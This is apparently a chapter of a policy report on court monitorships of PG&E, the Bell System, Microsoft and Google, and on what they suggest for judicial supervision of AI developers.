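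PG&E's *Response to Order to Show Cause* (2019) estimated that the company would have to remove at least 100 million trees, which would take more than 650,000 full-time workers and cost $75 billion to $150 billion. The company argued that shutting off the power could endanger patients and disrupt water supplies and emergency services. It also argued that Congress and the state had given these decisions to expert regulators, and that a probation hearing left out many of the people affected.

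These estimates suited PG&E, but its objection that the plan treated every part of a 70,000-square-mile territory alike was especially strong, because crews would spend time on low-risk areas that they could have spent on dangerous ones. Federal prosecutors also opposed the conditions as drafted and wanted the monitor and other experts to review them first, according to Courthouse News.

At a hearing on January 30, Alsup found that PG&E had violated its probation by not properly reporting how it resolved an investigation into a 2017 fire, Claims Journal (2019) reported. He did not adopt the new conditions. PG&E had filed for bankruptcy the day before because of its liability for the fires.

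### What the judge adopted

In April 2019 Alsup adopted milder conditions. PG&E had to obey the state's tree-clearance laws, meet the targets in its own wildfire plan, keep accurate records and spend enough to do all this. It could not pay dividends until it complied with the tree-clearance laws. The monitor would make unannounced inspections.

PG&E said that, with tens of millions of trees near its lines, it could not comply perfectly. It wanted Alsup to find a violation only if state officials had found one first, but he did not adopt that limit. The state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), accepted most of the conditions but warned that the monitor might duplicate the work of an evaluator already chosen under the CPUC's own rules, according to Reorg, a financial news service.

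Alsup had urged PG&E to shut off power during dangerous winds but did not order it to. The company fought the idea at first, but shut off power eight times in 2019. Its crews then found 365 fallen trees and branches on the lines, and the company estimated that 291 of them would probably have caused sparks if the power had been on. Fires from its distribution lines, the lower lines that run past trees, destroyed no homes and killed nobody that season.

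The judge's later proposals also ended in compromise. In April 2020 he ordered PG&E to employ its own tree inspectors, because the contractors' work was unreliable, and added stricter rules for its towers. PG&E objected that the new conditions would undermine safety, and he suspended them. In August he approved weaker terms that the company, prosecutors and monitor had proposed together, Courthouse News reported. PG&E would hire about 30 inspectors, track the age of critical tower parts and replace badly worn hooks within 90 days.

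That September a tree fell on a line that PG&E had left on during a windstorm and started the Zogg Fire, which killed four people. The company had relaxed its criteria for shut-offs after complaints about its 2019 shut-offs. Alsup then considered making it shut off lines threatened by nearby trees. The CPUC and the state's emergency office warned that this would roughly double the number of shut-offs, and his April 2021 ruling stopped far short of that proposal, according to RCRC, an association of rural counties. By the end of its probation, PG&E had begun considering nearby trees when deciding on shut-offs anyway.

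### What the monitor found

In 2019 the monitor's team walked more than 550 miles of line in areas with a high risk of fire. It found 3,280 risky trees, including 15 urgent hazards, that PG&E's contractors had missed along stretches they had just inspected. PG&E's records also listed work on ten trees as done when it was not. In one case a tree had burn marks from touching a live wire, months after contractors had reported trimming it.

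State officials had noticed some of these problems. In 2019 regulators sent PG&E more than 40 notices about trees too close to its lines, and Cal Fire identified 75 dangerous trees and branches. The monitor added systematic checks of work the company had declared complete, so he could estimate how often its records were wrong.

The monitor also found that PG&E was doing much of its extra tree-clearing in the wrong places. In 2020, only 6.3% of it was in the riskiest tenth of the high-risk areas, according to the company's own model. PG&E was largely meeting its state-approved targets for this work, which counted miles cleared regardless of risk. After the monitor told the judge in October 2020, the company changed its priorities, and the share rose to 82.8% in 2021.

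PG&E also had a target for strengthening power lines, which it met in 2019 and 2020 only by counting lines it had rebuilt after fires, including the Camp Fire. The monitor's final report therefore gives two examples of poor compliance metrics. An AI developer could similarly meet a target for the number of safety tests by running many easy ones.

The tree work improved. By 2021, 99.5% of the trees that the monitor checked in the areas with extra clearing met PG&E's standard, up from 98.6% in late 2019. But he estimated that crews had still missed about 60,000 trees that year across all the high-risk areas. Pole inspections seemed to get worse. The monitor found problems that PG&E's inspectors had missed on 27% of the poles and similar structures he sampled in 2021, compared with 12% in 2019, though few of these problems were emergencies. PG&E also had more than 500,000 repairs outstanding.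 One of them was a rotten crossarm that it had identified in 2019 and should have repaired by February 2020. The crossarm broke in June 2021 and started a small fire.

### Why Alsup called it a failure

Alsup published his *Final Comments of District Court Upon Expiration of PG&E's Probation* (2022) six days before the probation ended. He wrote that probation is meant to rehabilitate an offender and that "I must acknowledge failure." By his count, PG&E started at least 31 wildfires while on probation, and they killed 113 people and burned 23,956 buildings and nearly 1.5 million acres. KQED's *PG&E Exits Federal Probation Despite What Judge Calls Five-Year 'Crime Spree'* reported 111 deaths, which matches the monitor's list of victims.

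The judge blamed two of PG&E's habits in particular. The company relied on contractors to find and cut dangerous trees, then blamed the contractors when a tree started a fire. It also preferred to keep the power on until it knew of a definite danger.

Alsup's main example of the second habit was the Dixie Fire of July 2021, which became the second-largest in California's history. PG&E learned at dawn that part of a ten-mile line had lost power, but took more than nine hours to reach the fault. Alsup explained that a fallen tree had blown two of the line's three fuses. The third wire stayed live, and current flowed through the tree into the ground until the tree caught fire. Cutting the power that morning would have prevented the fire. The only customer still receiving power was a railway whose signals had batteries.

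PG&E's *Response to Request for a Final Report* (2021) was more favourable. It described the grid as "fundamentally safer" and attributed this partly to the court and the monitor.

Most of the losses Alsup counted came before he adopted his first conditions on wildfires in April 2019. By his own figures, the fires of 2017 and 2018 account for 108 of the 113 deaths (about 95%) and 22,049 of the burned buildings (about 92%). The timing therefore supports PG&E more than his totals suggest, because the supervision he judged a failure had not properly begun when those fires occurred.

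This does not prove that the conditions worked. The Dixie Fire alone burned almost a million acres, and it would probably have killed many more people if it had reached a densely populated area. Wind and drought also vary from year to year. Alsup was right that PG&E remained dangerous, but "failure" seems too harsh for the period after April 2019, when the power shut-offs and better-targeted tree work probably saved lives.

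### Whether he could follow the engineering

Alsup generally understood how particular fires started. In early 2019 he tentatively identified trees falling onto power lines as the main recurring cause, and prosecutors agreed, although they had seen only redacted reports. In the Dixie case, a PG&E worker twice radioed that a tree had started the fire, but later testified that lightning might have started it. Weather records showed clear skies, and Cal Fire confirmed that the tree was the cause.

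Alsup was less successful at designing rules for the whole grid. His 2019 plan left little room to weigh the risk of fire against the harm from an outage, or the danger from trees in one district against the danger in another. Lon Fuller thought courts were unsuited to this kind of problem. But the experts were not always right either. PG&E had resisted power shut-offs that the monitor concluded had "almost certainly saved lives".

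The monitor was most useful when he gave Alsup evidence that was easy to understand, such as a photograph of a burnt tree beside a record that it had been trimmed. A judge supervising an AI developer could similarly compare the developer's safety claims with a sample of its test results. The judge would need much more help from experts to decide which tests the developer should run.

### Why the sanctions had little force

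The fines were very small for a company of PG&E's size. In 2020 it pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over the Camp Fire and agreed to a fine of $3.5 million, while it expected to pay victims $13.5 billion. A much larger fine might have got the company's attention, but it could also have reduced the money available for repairs or raised customers' bills.

No judge could realistically close PG&E, because its customers had no other power lines. A court could more easily order an AI developer to withdraw a dangerous model, since many customers could switch to a rival's.

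The ban on dividends was better targeted, because it put pressure on shareholders without taking money from safety work. KQED's *Judge* reported Alsup's complaint that PG&E had paid its shareholders $4.5 billion while it "let the tree budget wither". But the company had suspended dividends before the ban, so it lost little at first. PG&E warned that a lasting ban would make it harder to raise money for improvements.

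Alsup also tried to make the company's leaders take responsibility. In May 2019 he ordered the directors and senior executives to visit Paradise and San Bruno and meet victims, and told a board committee to track the safety work. But PG&E had five chief executives and at least 45 directors during the monitorship so, as in Oakland's police department, new leaders kept inheriting promises that others had made.

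### After the probation

Many victims asked Alsup to extend the probation. Under the closest precedent, he probably could not go beyond five years, and he declined to try without a request from prosecutors. A civil consent decree could have lasted until PG&E met its duties. Alsup estimated that the company was still at least seven years from catching up on its tree clearing, or 2029 at the earliest. As the probation ended, he recommended splitting PG&E into smaller utilities but did not order it.

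Soon afterwards the state gave PG&E a safety certificate because the company had met the legal requirements, according to *Despite Shortfalls, PG&E Exits Criminal Probation and is Awarded Safety Certificate* (Dalton, 2022). The federal monitor had warned that PG&E could meet the state's requirements and still be unsafe.

Other monitors took over some of his work. The CPUC approved an independent safety monitor, partly because of his findings. In April 2022 a state court judgment over the Dixie Fire created another monitorship. The consultancy FEP runs it and checks samples of PG&E's inspections and tree patrols. FEP's *Sonoma Second Annual Compliance Report* (2024) identified deficiencies more than two years after the probation ended.

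## The Bell System and Microsoft antitrust decrees

Judge Alsup supervised how one company looked after its power lines. Judge Harold Greene, of the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., had the broader task of deciding, for 12 years, which businesses seven telephone companies could enter. Another judge of the same court later supervised Microsoft with the help of software experts who could read its source code. These cases are among the closest precedents for supervising an AI developer, because both involved companies whose products were changing quickly.

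### The break-up and its restrictions

Until 1984 the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, ran most of the country's local telephone service and nearly all of its long-distance service, and made most of its telephone equipment. The Justice Department sued in 1974, arguing that AT&T used its control of local lines to hold back rivals in long-distance service and equipment. The Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"* describes the trial Greene was conducting in 1981 as the largest antitrust case in American history up to that time.

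The parties settled in January 1982. Greene approved a revised version of the settlement that August in *United States v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1982), and the Supreme Court affirmed the judgment six months later. AT&T kept its long-distance and manufacturing businesses but gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional companies in 1984.

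Each regional company still had a near-monopoly on the wires into people's homes. It could have given its own long-distance service better connections than a rival's, or made local customers pay for its other ventures. The decree therefore barred the regional companies from providing long-distance or information services, manufacturing telephone equipment, and entering most businesses unrelated to telephones.

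The companies could ask for exceptions, known as waivers. Greene (1984), in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc*, called the question of new businesses perhaps the most important to arise since he approved the break-up plan. He required the companies to submit each request to the Justice Department for review before he ruled.

The outcome often depended on which legal test applied. Under the stricter test, a company had to show that there was no substantial possibility that it could use its monopoly to impede competition in the new market. If none of the parties to the decree objected, Greene asked only whether the change was in the public interest. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Response of the United States to Motion of Bellsouth Corp.* (1995) notes that, under a 1992 appeals court ruling, an objection from AT&T alone was enough to trigger the stricter test. AT&T could therefore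 make it harder for a future competitor to enter AT&T's market.

### A judge stricter than the plaintiff

The Justice Department had promised to report every three years on whether the restrictions were still needed, as Judge Williams recalled in a 1993 appeals court opinion. In its first report, in 1987, the department recommended lifting most of them. Greene (1987), in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc*, freed the companies to enter businesses unrelated to telecommunications but kept the bans on long-distance service and manufacturing. In March 1988 he let them transmit information services that other firms had created. He said strict controls had to remain because the companies were still engaging in "anti-competitive" practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regional Phone Firm Curbs Must Remain, Greene Says*. He lifted the rest of the ban on information services in 1991,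 after the appeals court told him to apply the easier test.

The department and all seven companies also appealed together when Greene refused to let the companies centralise part of the signalling for long-distance calls, and Judge Silberman wrote the appeals court's 1992 opinion. A judge had already entered this decree, unlike those for the police in Minneapolis and Louisville, so Greene could keep restrictions that the department no longer wanted, which left one unelected judge in charge of policy for an industry.

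The decree had no expiry date. When the companies complained that the department had stopped writing its three-yearly reports, the department cited Greene's 1989 ruling that it could decide whether and when to file another.

### The wait for permission

In one early ruling, Greene disposed of all 13 pending waiver requests at once, but the work soon grew. The Justice Department completed 46 reviews in 1988 and 40 in 1995, according to its *Response of the United States in Opposition to Petition for a Writ of Mandamus* (1996), but fewer than 40 in 1992, 1993 and 1994 combined. The companies filed more new requests in 1995 than in the previous three years together, so the backlog did not fall. These figures cover only the department's reviews, after which Greene still needed time to rule.

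One request was still unresolved after more than eight years. In September 1986 Ameritech, the regional company for the Midwest, asked to fund manufacturers' research in return for royalties on what they sold to other customers. Greene refused, but in 1993 the appeals court told him to reconsider. The Justice Department supported the idea in March 1995, provided that a telephone company paid no more for the resulting products than other buyers did. Otherwise the company could deliberately overpay, and the manufacturer could use the money to undercut its rivals. That April, 22 small manufacturers asked Greene for a final decision. The House Judiciary Committee's hearing record, *Telecommunications* (1995), includes their filing.

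Ameritech told the same hearing about a plan to open its local network to rivals in exchange for permission to enter the long-distance market. It had taken the plan to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the industry's regulator, in March 1993, and proposed a smaller trial to the Justice Department at the end of that year. The proposal, which covered Chicago and Grand Rapids, did not reach Greene until April 1995. Ameritech also needed approval from state regulators, and called the whole process an "obstacle course".

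The Justice Department replied that the companies caused some of the delay themselves. They often narrowed a request to win the department's support when they could have taken the original straight to Greene. The department had also offered to accept court-supervised timetables for its reviews. Even so, neither a long negotiation nor a hearing without the department's support was an attractive option.

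Rubin and Dezhbakhsh (1995), in *Costs of delay and rent‐seeking under the modification of final judgment*, estimated that the delays cost far more than the reviews were worth, even if every decision was correct. Most requests eventually succeeded, but the reviews may still have had some value, because companies improved some proposals to get them approved and presumably never filed the worst ones.

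The committee's chairman, Henry Hyde, proposed a bill that would have given the Justice Department 180 days to decide on a company's request to enter long-distance service or manufacturing. If the department missed the deadline, the request would have been approved automatically. The bill would also have required the department to prove the danger to competition, instead of requiring the company to disprove it. An order requiring a court's approval before an AI developer released each model would raise the same question of whether to set a deadline. Automatic approval after a deadline could prevent a slow review from keeping a model off the market until it was obsolete, but it could also allow the release of a dangerous model.

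### Whether one judge should have done this

The best evidence for the decree came from new competitors. Timothy Regan of Corning, a glass company, told Hyde's committee that Corning had offered AT&T its optical fibre in 1972. AT&T's scientists were thrilled, but its managers asked why they should buy something that AT&T could one day make itself. Corning had a reason to build a factory only after the 1982 settlement, when the long-distance company MCI ordered 100,000 kilometres of fibre. Corning had an interest in keeping the telephone companies out of manufacturing, but it was willing to let them in with safeguards.

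This story supports the break-up more than it supports the later rulings. Once AT&T no longer owned the local companies, they had less reason to refuse a good product from an outsider, and nobody had to check their motives for each purchase. It was harder for a court to decide whether those companies could fund a manufacturer's research, because the effects on prices, small manufacturers and future competition all depended on one another, like the strands of Lon Fuller's spider's web.

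Thomas Kauper, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division when it sued AT&T, accepted the criticism that the government had no complete plan for the industry. But he argued that it missed the point, because antitrust law exists to preserve competition unless Congress clearly directs otherwise (Kauper, 2009). Judge Greene also saw the case as a matter of enforcing the law, according to RCR Wireless' *D.C. Notes*, a trade-press column. This is a good defence of bringing the case, but a less convincing one of 12 years of rulings on individual products. In *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc*, Greene (1995) was still considering whether the Bell companies could carry long-distance calls for their mobile customers.

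Congress replaced the decree in February 1996. In the decree's last weeks, three of the companies asked the appeals court to make Greene rule on their pending waiver requests, because the new law would preserve any waiver he had already granted. The Justice Department opposed this as a way around Congress's choices.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 let the regional Bell companies offer long-distance service outside their own regions immediately. To offer it within their regions, they first had to open their local networks to rivals and get the FCC's approval. The FCC had 90 days to decide each application, but no company won approval until December 1999. Replacing the judge with a specialist agency and a deadline did not make entry quick, mainly because the companies still had to meet the conditions.

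### Lawrence Lessig's short appointment

Microsoft agreed to its first antitrust decree in 1994. The decree limited the company's Windows licences with computer makers to one year (Miller and Sandrock, 2025, *Defaulting to the Status Quo*). Miller led the case for the government. The decree also barred Microsoft from requiring computer makers to take another product to get Windows, but allowed it to develop "integrated products".

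In October 1997 the Justice Department accused Microsoft of breaking the decree by requiring computer makers to take its web browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows 95. Microsoft answered that the two were one integrated product. In December Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson declined to hold the company in contempt but temporarily barred the practice. In the same order he appointed Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who studied the internet, as special master to take evidence and propose findings of fact and conclusions of law by the end of May 1998.

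Microsoft had not agreed to this. It also accused Lessig of bias, citing an email in which he joked to someone at Netscape, the maker of a rival browser, that he had sold his soul by installing Internet Explorer. Jackson kept him on, but the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended Lessig's work in February.

In June 1998, in *United States v. Microsoft Corp.*, the D.C. Circuit set aside Jackson's appointment of Lessig as special master. Rule 53 then required an "exceptional condition" for an appointment, and the court held that neither the technical difficulty of the case nor the need for speed qualified. Its main objection was that Jackson had given Lessig the question of whether Windows and the browser were one product. The answer would largely determine whether Microsoft had broken the decree, so it was the judge's responsibility to decide. The court treated masters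 who help carry out a remedy differently, because by then the judge has already decided who is liable.

A judge could therefore use an expert to check whether an AI developer was carrying out an order, but would have much weaker legal grounds for asking the expert to decide whether the developer had broken the law. The judge could get technical or legal advice on that question in other ways. In the later Microsoft case, for example, Jackson invited Lessig to file a friend-of-the-court brief, which the parties could answer and Jackson could ignore.

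### Three experts inside Microsoft

The Justice Department and a group of states brought that larger case in May 1998. Jackson found that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly and ordered the company split in two. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit upheld that finding but reversed the break-up order. The Justice Department and some of the states then settled, and Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly approved the judgment in 2002. It barred Microsoft from punishing computer makers that promoted rival software and required it to share certain technical information. The judgment was due to last five years.

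The judgment also created a technical committee of three experts in software design and programming. The plaintiffs chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Members could not have worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the previous year, and could not work for either in the two years after they left. Each served for 30 months, after which whoever had chosen that member could propose reappointing or replacing them.

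Microsoft paid for the committee and gave it offices at the company's headquarters. The committee could hire staff and consultants with the plaintiffs' approval, and it built up a team of engineers. It could interview employees, inspect documents and study the source code of Windows under a confidentiality agreement. These powers were far broader than those Michael Bromwich had as Apple's monitor.

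The committee received and investigated complaints and could try to settle them with Microsoft, but it had no power to give the company orders. It reported to the plaintiffs every six months and had to tell them promptly if it suspected a violation. The plaintiffs then decided whether to go to the judge.

The committee's members could not speak publicly about their work or testify in court, and nobody could use their findings as evidence. These limits made it easier for Microsoft to give them access to its code, because doing so did not hand evidence directly to its opponents. But in a contempt hearing, the plaintiffs would have had to prove any violation the committee found again with their own evidence. The public learned about the committee's work mostly through joint status reports that the plaintiffs and Microsoft submitted to Judge Kollar-Kotelly.

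### Instructions for rival software

The committee's biggest job concerned communication protocols, the rules computers follow when they exchange information. An office PC uses them, for example, to log in to the company network or open a file on a server. Microsoft made both Windows for PCs and software for servers, so its engineers knew exactly how the two communicated. Rivals had to work it out by studying network traffic.

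The judgment required Microsoft to license these protocols to rivals on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The plaintiffs hoped that better server software from other companies would eventually make customers less dependent on Windows. Licensing began in 2002 and covered more than 100 protocols, but few companies signed up at first. Microsoft simplified the terms and reduced the fees after complaints.

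The documentation was harder to fix. Microsoft had never written a full description of many of the protocols for outsiders, and the first versions had gaps and errors. Because a description can look complete to a reader and still omit something a programmer needs, the committee had engineers write working software from the documents alone. Microsoft also developed tools to compare the documents with real network traffic. The testers logged each defect and ranked it by importance.

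Microsoft fell behind in correcting its technical documentation. By the spring of 2006, correcting individual pages clearly would not be enough, so the company agreed to rewrite the documents to a common specification it had worked out with the committee. Hundreds of employees and contractors eventually worked on the project. In 2008 Microsoft also put about 30,000 pages of technical documentation online for anyone to read.

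After the rewrite, the status reports still listed many hundreds of open issues, partly because the engineers were testing documents that nobody had tested before. The number of open issues was therefore a poor measure of compliance by itself, since it could rise because Microsoft was doing worse or because the committee was looking harder. The number of serious defects per protocol, measured with the same tests each time, and the time Microsoft took to fix them would have been more informative. A count of the faults found in an AI model would be misleading for the same reason.

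Because of the delays, the judgment lasted much longer than planned. In 2006 Microsoft agreed to extend the protocol provisions by two years, from November 2007 to November 2009. In January 2008 Kollar-Kotelly granted a request from a group of states to extend most of the remaining provisions to the same date, over Microsoft's objection. She reasoned that without usable documents, the parts of the judgment had never worked together as intended. She did not present the extension as a punishment. In 2009 the parties agreed to another 18 months, and the judgment expired on May 12, 2011.

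### What the committee achieved

The committee had good access and expertise, which other supervisors often lacked. Its engineers could read the source code and found defects that a lawyer reading the documents would almost certainly have missed. Cooper, van den Boom and Arnao (2024), in *Considerations for Effective Search Competition Remedies*, call the committee a good precedent for monitoring technical compliance.

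Microsoft's experience in Europe suggests what can happen without such a committee. In 2009 the company promised the European Commission that it would show Windows users a screen for choosing a browser. It later dropped the screen in an update to Windows 7, and nobody noticed for 14 months. The Commission fined Microsoft in 2013. Anyone with an affected computer could have spotted the missing screen. Errors in protocol documents are harder to detect because only people who try to use the documents can find them.

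But a committee that finds faults cannot make a company fix them quickly. Kollar-Kotelly responded mainly by extending the judgment, which kept Microsoft under supervision but did little to hurry it. The European Commission, which had separately ordered Microsoft to document protocols for servers, fined the company €280.5 million in 2006 and €899 million in 2008, although a court later reduced the second fine. The fines did not produce good documentation quickly either, so the difficulty of the work probably caused some of the delay.

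When the judgment took effect in 2002, most people used the internet through a Windows PC. Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007, and by 2011 much of the competition was over phones and services that ran in a web browser, though Windows still ran on the great majority of PCs. The protocol documents were much better by then, but the competition they were meant to encourage had mostly come from elsewhere.

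Cooper and colleagues criticise courts for asking whether a company obeyed an order instead of whether the order restored competition. They suggest setting targets for results, such as how many users switch to a rival, and changing the remedy if the market does not meet them. In the Microsoft case, such a target might have led the plaintiffs to ask sooner whether the protocols were still worth so much effort. It could also have held Microsoft responsible for things beyond its control, since customers may ignore a rival's product even when it works perfectly with Windows.

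Supporters of the judgment give it more credit. When the judgment expired, the Justice Department said it had stopped Microsoft from excluding rivals and had protected new products that ran on Windows. On this view, companies such as Google could grow because Microsoft could no longer punish computer makers for promoting rivals' software. In 2007, for example, Microsoft agreed to change Windows Vista after Google complained that it put rival programs for searching a user's files at a disadvantage. Miller and Sandrock also note that Google's challenge to Microsoft followed the antitrust cases.

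No one can know how Microsoft would have treated Google without the judgment. The trial itself and the threat of a break-up may also have made Microsoft more cautious. But the supporters' account is more plausible for the bans on retaliation than for the protocol programme, because the bans applied from the start and did not depend on any documents. They were also easier to follow, because Microsoft only had to stop doing something. Judge Amit Mehta nevertheless created a technical committee for Google in 2025, in a judgment that also requires Google to share data with its rivals.

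## Google's technical committee and the remedies that cover generative AI

Google runs the dominant search engine and also trains the Gemini AI models, so its technical committee already supervises an AI developer. The committee enforces competition rules and has no authority over the safety of Google's models. But it can inspect the company's code and algorithms, as an AI safety committee would need to. Its first year also gives some idea of how long it takes to set up such a committee while the company is appealing.

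### What Judge Mehta ordered

In August 2024 Judge Mehta, of the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements shown with search results. Google had paid companies such as Apple, Samsung and Verizon billions of dollars a year to make its search engine the default on their devices. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022, according to *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026).

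The Justice Department and the states that sued wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser and, under certain conditions, its Android operating system. Mehta rejected both sales in September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025). He also let Google keep paying for default placement, because a ban would have hurt the companies that receive the money. The two sides then disagreed about what his ruling meant and sent him competing drafts, which delayed the detailed terms until the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued its *Final Judgment* (2025) in December.

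Much of the judgment consists of bans. Google cannot require a phone maker to take its search app or Chrome in order to get the Google Play app store. It cannot pay a phone maker or carrier to keep rival search engines off a device, and its deals for default placement must end after a year.

The remaining remedies are meant to help "qualified competitors" catch up. Google must give them, at marginal cost, a list of the web addresses in its search index, with details such as when it last visited each page. It must also share, at least twice over the life of the judgment, user data that it fed into two of its internal models. It does not have to share its algorithms, ranking signals or finished language models. Qualified competitors can also license Google's search results and text advertisements for five years. They can use Google's results for up to 40% of their American queries in the first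 year, and the limit then falls so that they have to build their own search engines.

To qualify, a company must protect the data, accept audits, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to compete in or with the search market. At Google's request, Mehta required companies to prove this again every year. The plaintiffs called that "unnecessary red tape" and proposed audits when something looked suspicious. Mehta replied that by the time anyone had a reason to audit, a company could already have misused the data. Microsoft's committee had no comparable duty to vet the companies its work was meant to help.

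### How AI came into a search case

Between the trial on Google's liability and the trial on remedies, AI chatbots became a serious potential rival to search engines. In the *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) accompanying the judgment, Mehta wrote that the remedies were now "as much about promoting competition" among search engines as about keeping Google from extending its dominance to AI. Google objected that AI products were outside the markets it had monopolised. Mehta, relying partly on the Microsoft case, held that the remedies could cover these products anyway because they do some of the same things as a search engine.

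The rise of AI brought more products under the judgment, but it also made Mehta more cautious and helped Google avoid some of the harshest terms. Vaheesan notes that Mehta cited competition from AI as a reason not to ban payments for default placement.

The two sides disagreed over which AI products the remedies should cover. The plaintiffs wanted to include anything that "involves or makes use of" generative AI, which would have included features of Gmail and Google Photos unrelated to search. Google proposed narrow definitions that might have covered little beyond its Gemini app and its voice assistant. Mehta adopted the plaintiffs' wording but limited it to products whose "principal functions" include answering questions on a wide range of topics.

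This definition is sensible because Google cannot escape it by renaming a product or moving it from an app to a website. But a product's main function can also change. Google might argue that an AI agent sold mainly to carry out tasks, such as writing software, falls outside the judgment even if it runs on the same model as the Gemini app.

The bans on tying and exclusive deals apply to Gemini much as they do to search. Google cannot require phone makers to install Gemini in order to get the app store, and it cannot pay them to keep rival chatbots off their phones. If Apple makes Gemini a default, the deal must end after a year and leave Apple free to promote other AI products. AI companies can also become qualified competitors and use Google's data in their chatbots. Mehta said OpenAI would have no trouble passing the annual check. None of these requirements covers how Google trains Gemini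 or tests it for dangers.

In his September opinion, excerpted in Picker's *Antitrust* (2025), Mehta refused to add general bans on retaliation and on evading the judgment, finding both too vague for Rule 65(d). The committee must still tell the plaintiffs immediately if it suspects that Google is trying to get around the judgment or its "intended purposes". But to have Google punished for this, the plaintiffs would have to show that it broke one of the judgment's specific duties. Otherwise they could only ask Mehta to change the judgment.

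### The committee's powers

The judgment calls for a committee of five "experts in some combination of software engineering, information retrieval, artificial intelligence", economics, behavioural science, and data privacy and security. The Justice Department chose the chair, a group of states led by Colorado chose another member, and Google chose a third. A majority of those three then picked the last two, so the plaintiffs' two choices could outvote Google's. Neither side had that advantage in choosing Microsoft's technical committee.

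Members must be able to do the job "in a fair and unbiased manner". Unless Mehta makes an exception, they cannot have worked for Google or a competitor in the previous six months, or for either side as an expert in the case. They cannot work for Google or a competitor while they serve or for a year afterwards. Both waiting periods are half as long as those in the Microsoft case. The rules also apply to the committee's staff, and "competitor" includes any company that offers an AI product of the kind the judgment covers. Many of the engineers who best understand such products work for these companies, so longer waiting periods would have made it even harder to recruit them.

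The committee can interview employees, copy documents and get reasonable access to any system that Google's own staff can use. Under a confidentiality agreement, it can "study, interrogate, and interact with the source code and algorithms". The power to interact matters for AI because reading the code behind a trained model reveals little about how the model will behave. An examiner can learn much more by running the model on chosen inputs.

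The members report to the plaintiffs every three months for the first three years, then every six months. They cannot speak publicly about their work. Unlike the findings of Microsoft's committee, their reports can serve as evidence when the plaintiffs ask Mehta to enforce the judgment. But nobody can make the members testify, so Google could face a damaging report without being able to question them about it. Justice Scalia objected to the reports on California's prisons partly for this reason.

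Google pays for the committee, and paying late is a violation. If Google thinks a bill is too high, it must object within ten days, put the disputed money in escrow and prove that the charge is unreasonable. It must normally cover the committee's legal costs in the dispute even if it wins. These terms would have prevented part of Apple's quarrel with its monitor over fees. But they did not set the members' pay, which became the subject of the first dispute.

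### The first year

The judgment required all five members to be in place by early February 2026. On January 21 Mehta approved the first three. The Justice Department had picked Tammy Savage, a former Microsoft executive, as chair, and the Colorado group had picked Gerry Campbell, a former AOL executive. Google had picked John Abowd, an economics professor at Cornell.

In February the plaintiffs told Mehta that the members should work full time and earn about as much as senior Silicon Valley executives. Google wanted part-time members, paid more like the expert witnesses in the case, according to PYMNTS's *Federal Judge Seeks Clarity on Roles and Pay for Oversight Panel* (2026). Google also asked for one-year terms, although the judgment gave these three members three years. Its lawyer argued that most of the work would come in the first year, so the company should be able to revisit the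 pay if the workload fell.

Mehta asked whether the parties would then have to start negotiating pay again within months, which mattered because annual negotiations would have given Google regular leverage over its supervisors. Much of the committee's workload will come later than Google predicted, because in its first year the committee mostly had to prepare for work that had not begun. Google was right that some tasks, such as designing the vetting process, come early.

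By June, Mehta had approved the last two members. Dirk Bergemann, a Yale professor of economics and computer science, studies online advertising auctions and markets for data. CJ Saretto, the chief technology officer of a legal services company, worked at Microsoft until 2015, partly on the *Halo* video games. The Justice Department told Mehta that Saretto understood AI, information retrieval and data security. Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly* reported that nobody opposed the two appointments, even though Saretto became the second committee member who had worked for Microsoft, which owns the rival search engine Bing.

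The same article described a dispute over what Google could learn about the committee's work. Companies that want Google's data have to show the committee their business plans. The Justice Department proposed letting Google see rivals' confidential information only if it appeared in the committee's final written recommendations or if the department approved a limited request. An executive at DuckDuckGo, a smaller search company, warned that giving Google a "seat at the table" would expose competitors' future plans. Google replied that it could not fairly contest a recommendation without seeing the evidence behind it.

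Both concerns were reasonable. Courts often deal with this problem by letting a company's outside lawyers see a rival's secrets if the lawyers agree not to share them with their client. At a hearing on June 23, Mehta said Google deserved more information about the committee and predicted that the two sides could settle future disputes "very quickly", according to May (2026) in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee*.

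The two sides were arguing again in October, when Google complained that the plaintiffs were trying to impose unreasonable measures that went beyond what Mehta had intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. The judgment made such disputes likely because it left many decisions for later. The plaintiffs and the committee still had to work out the privacy safeguards and licence terms, and Mehta still had to decide how often Google would share user data and how fast the limit on borrowed search results would fall. Leaving technical details to experts avoids setting the wrong ones in advance, but it gives a reluctant company many more chances to object.

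### The appeals and the delay

Both sides have appealed. In July the government's lawyers asked the D.C. Circuit to uphold the finding against Google but stop the company from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states argued that Google would otherwise remain free to buy future defaults with money from its past violations. Google wants the court to reverse the whole verdict, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (quoted in MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). Both sides asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. If Google wins completely, the committee will lose its legal basis.

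Google had also asked Mehta to pause the data-sharing and licensing duties during the appeal. He refused because those duties would not start for months and so could not yet harm the company. But the Justice Department must give 45 days' notice before any rival gets access, so that Google can ask again for a pause.

By early December 2026, the bans on exclusive deals had been in force for ten months, and the committee had its five members. There was no public sign that any rival had received Google's data or search results under the judgment, although several companies had told the Justice Department by February that they were interested.

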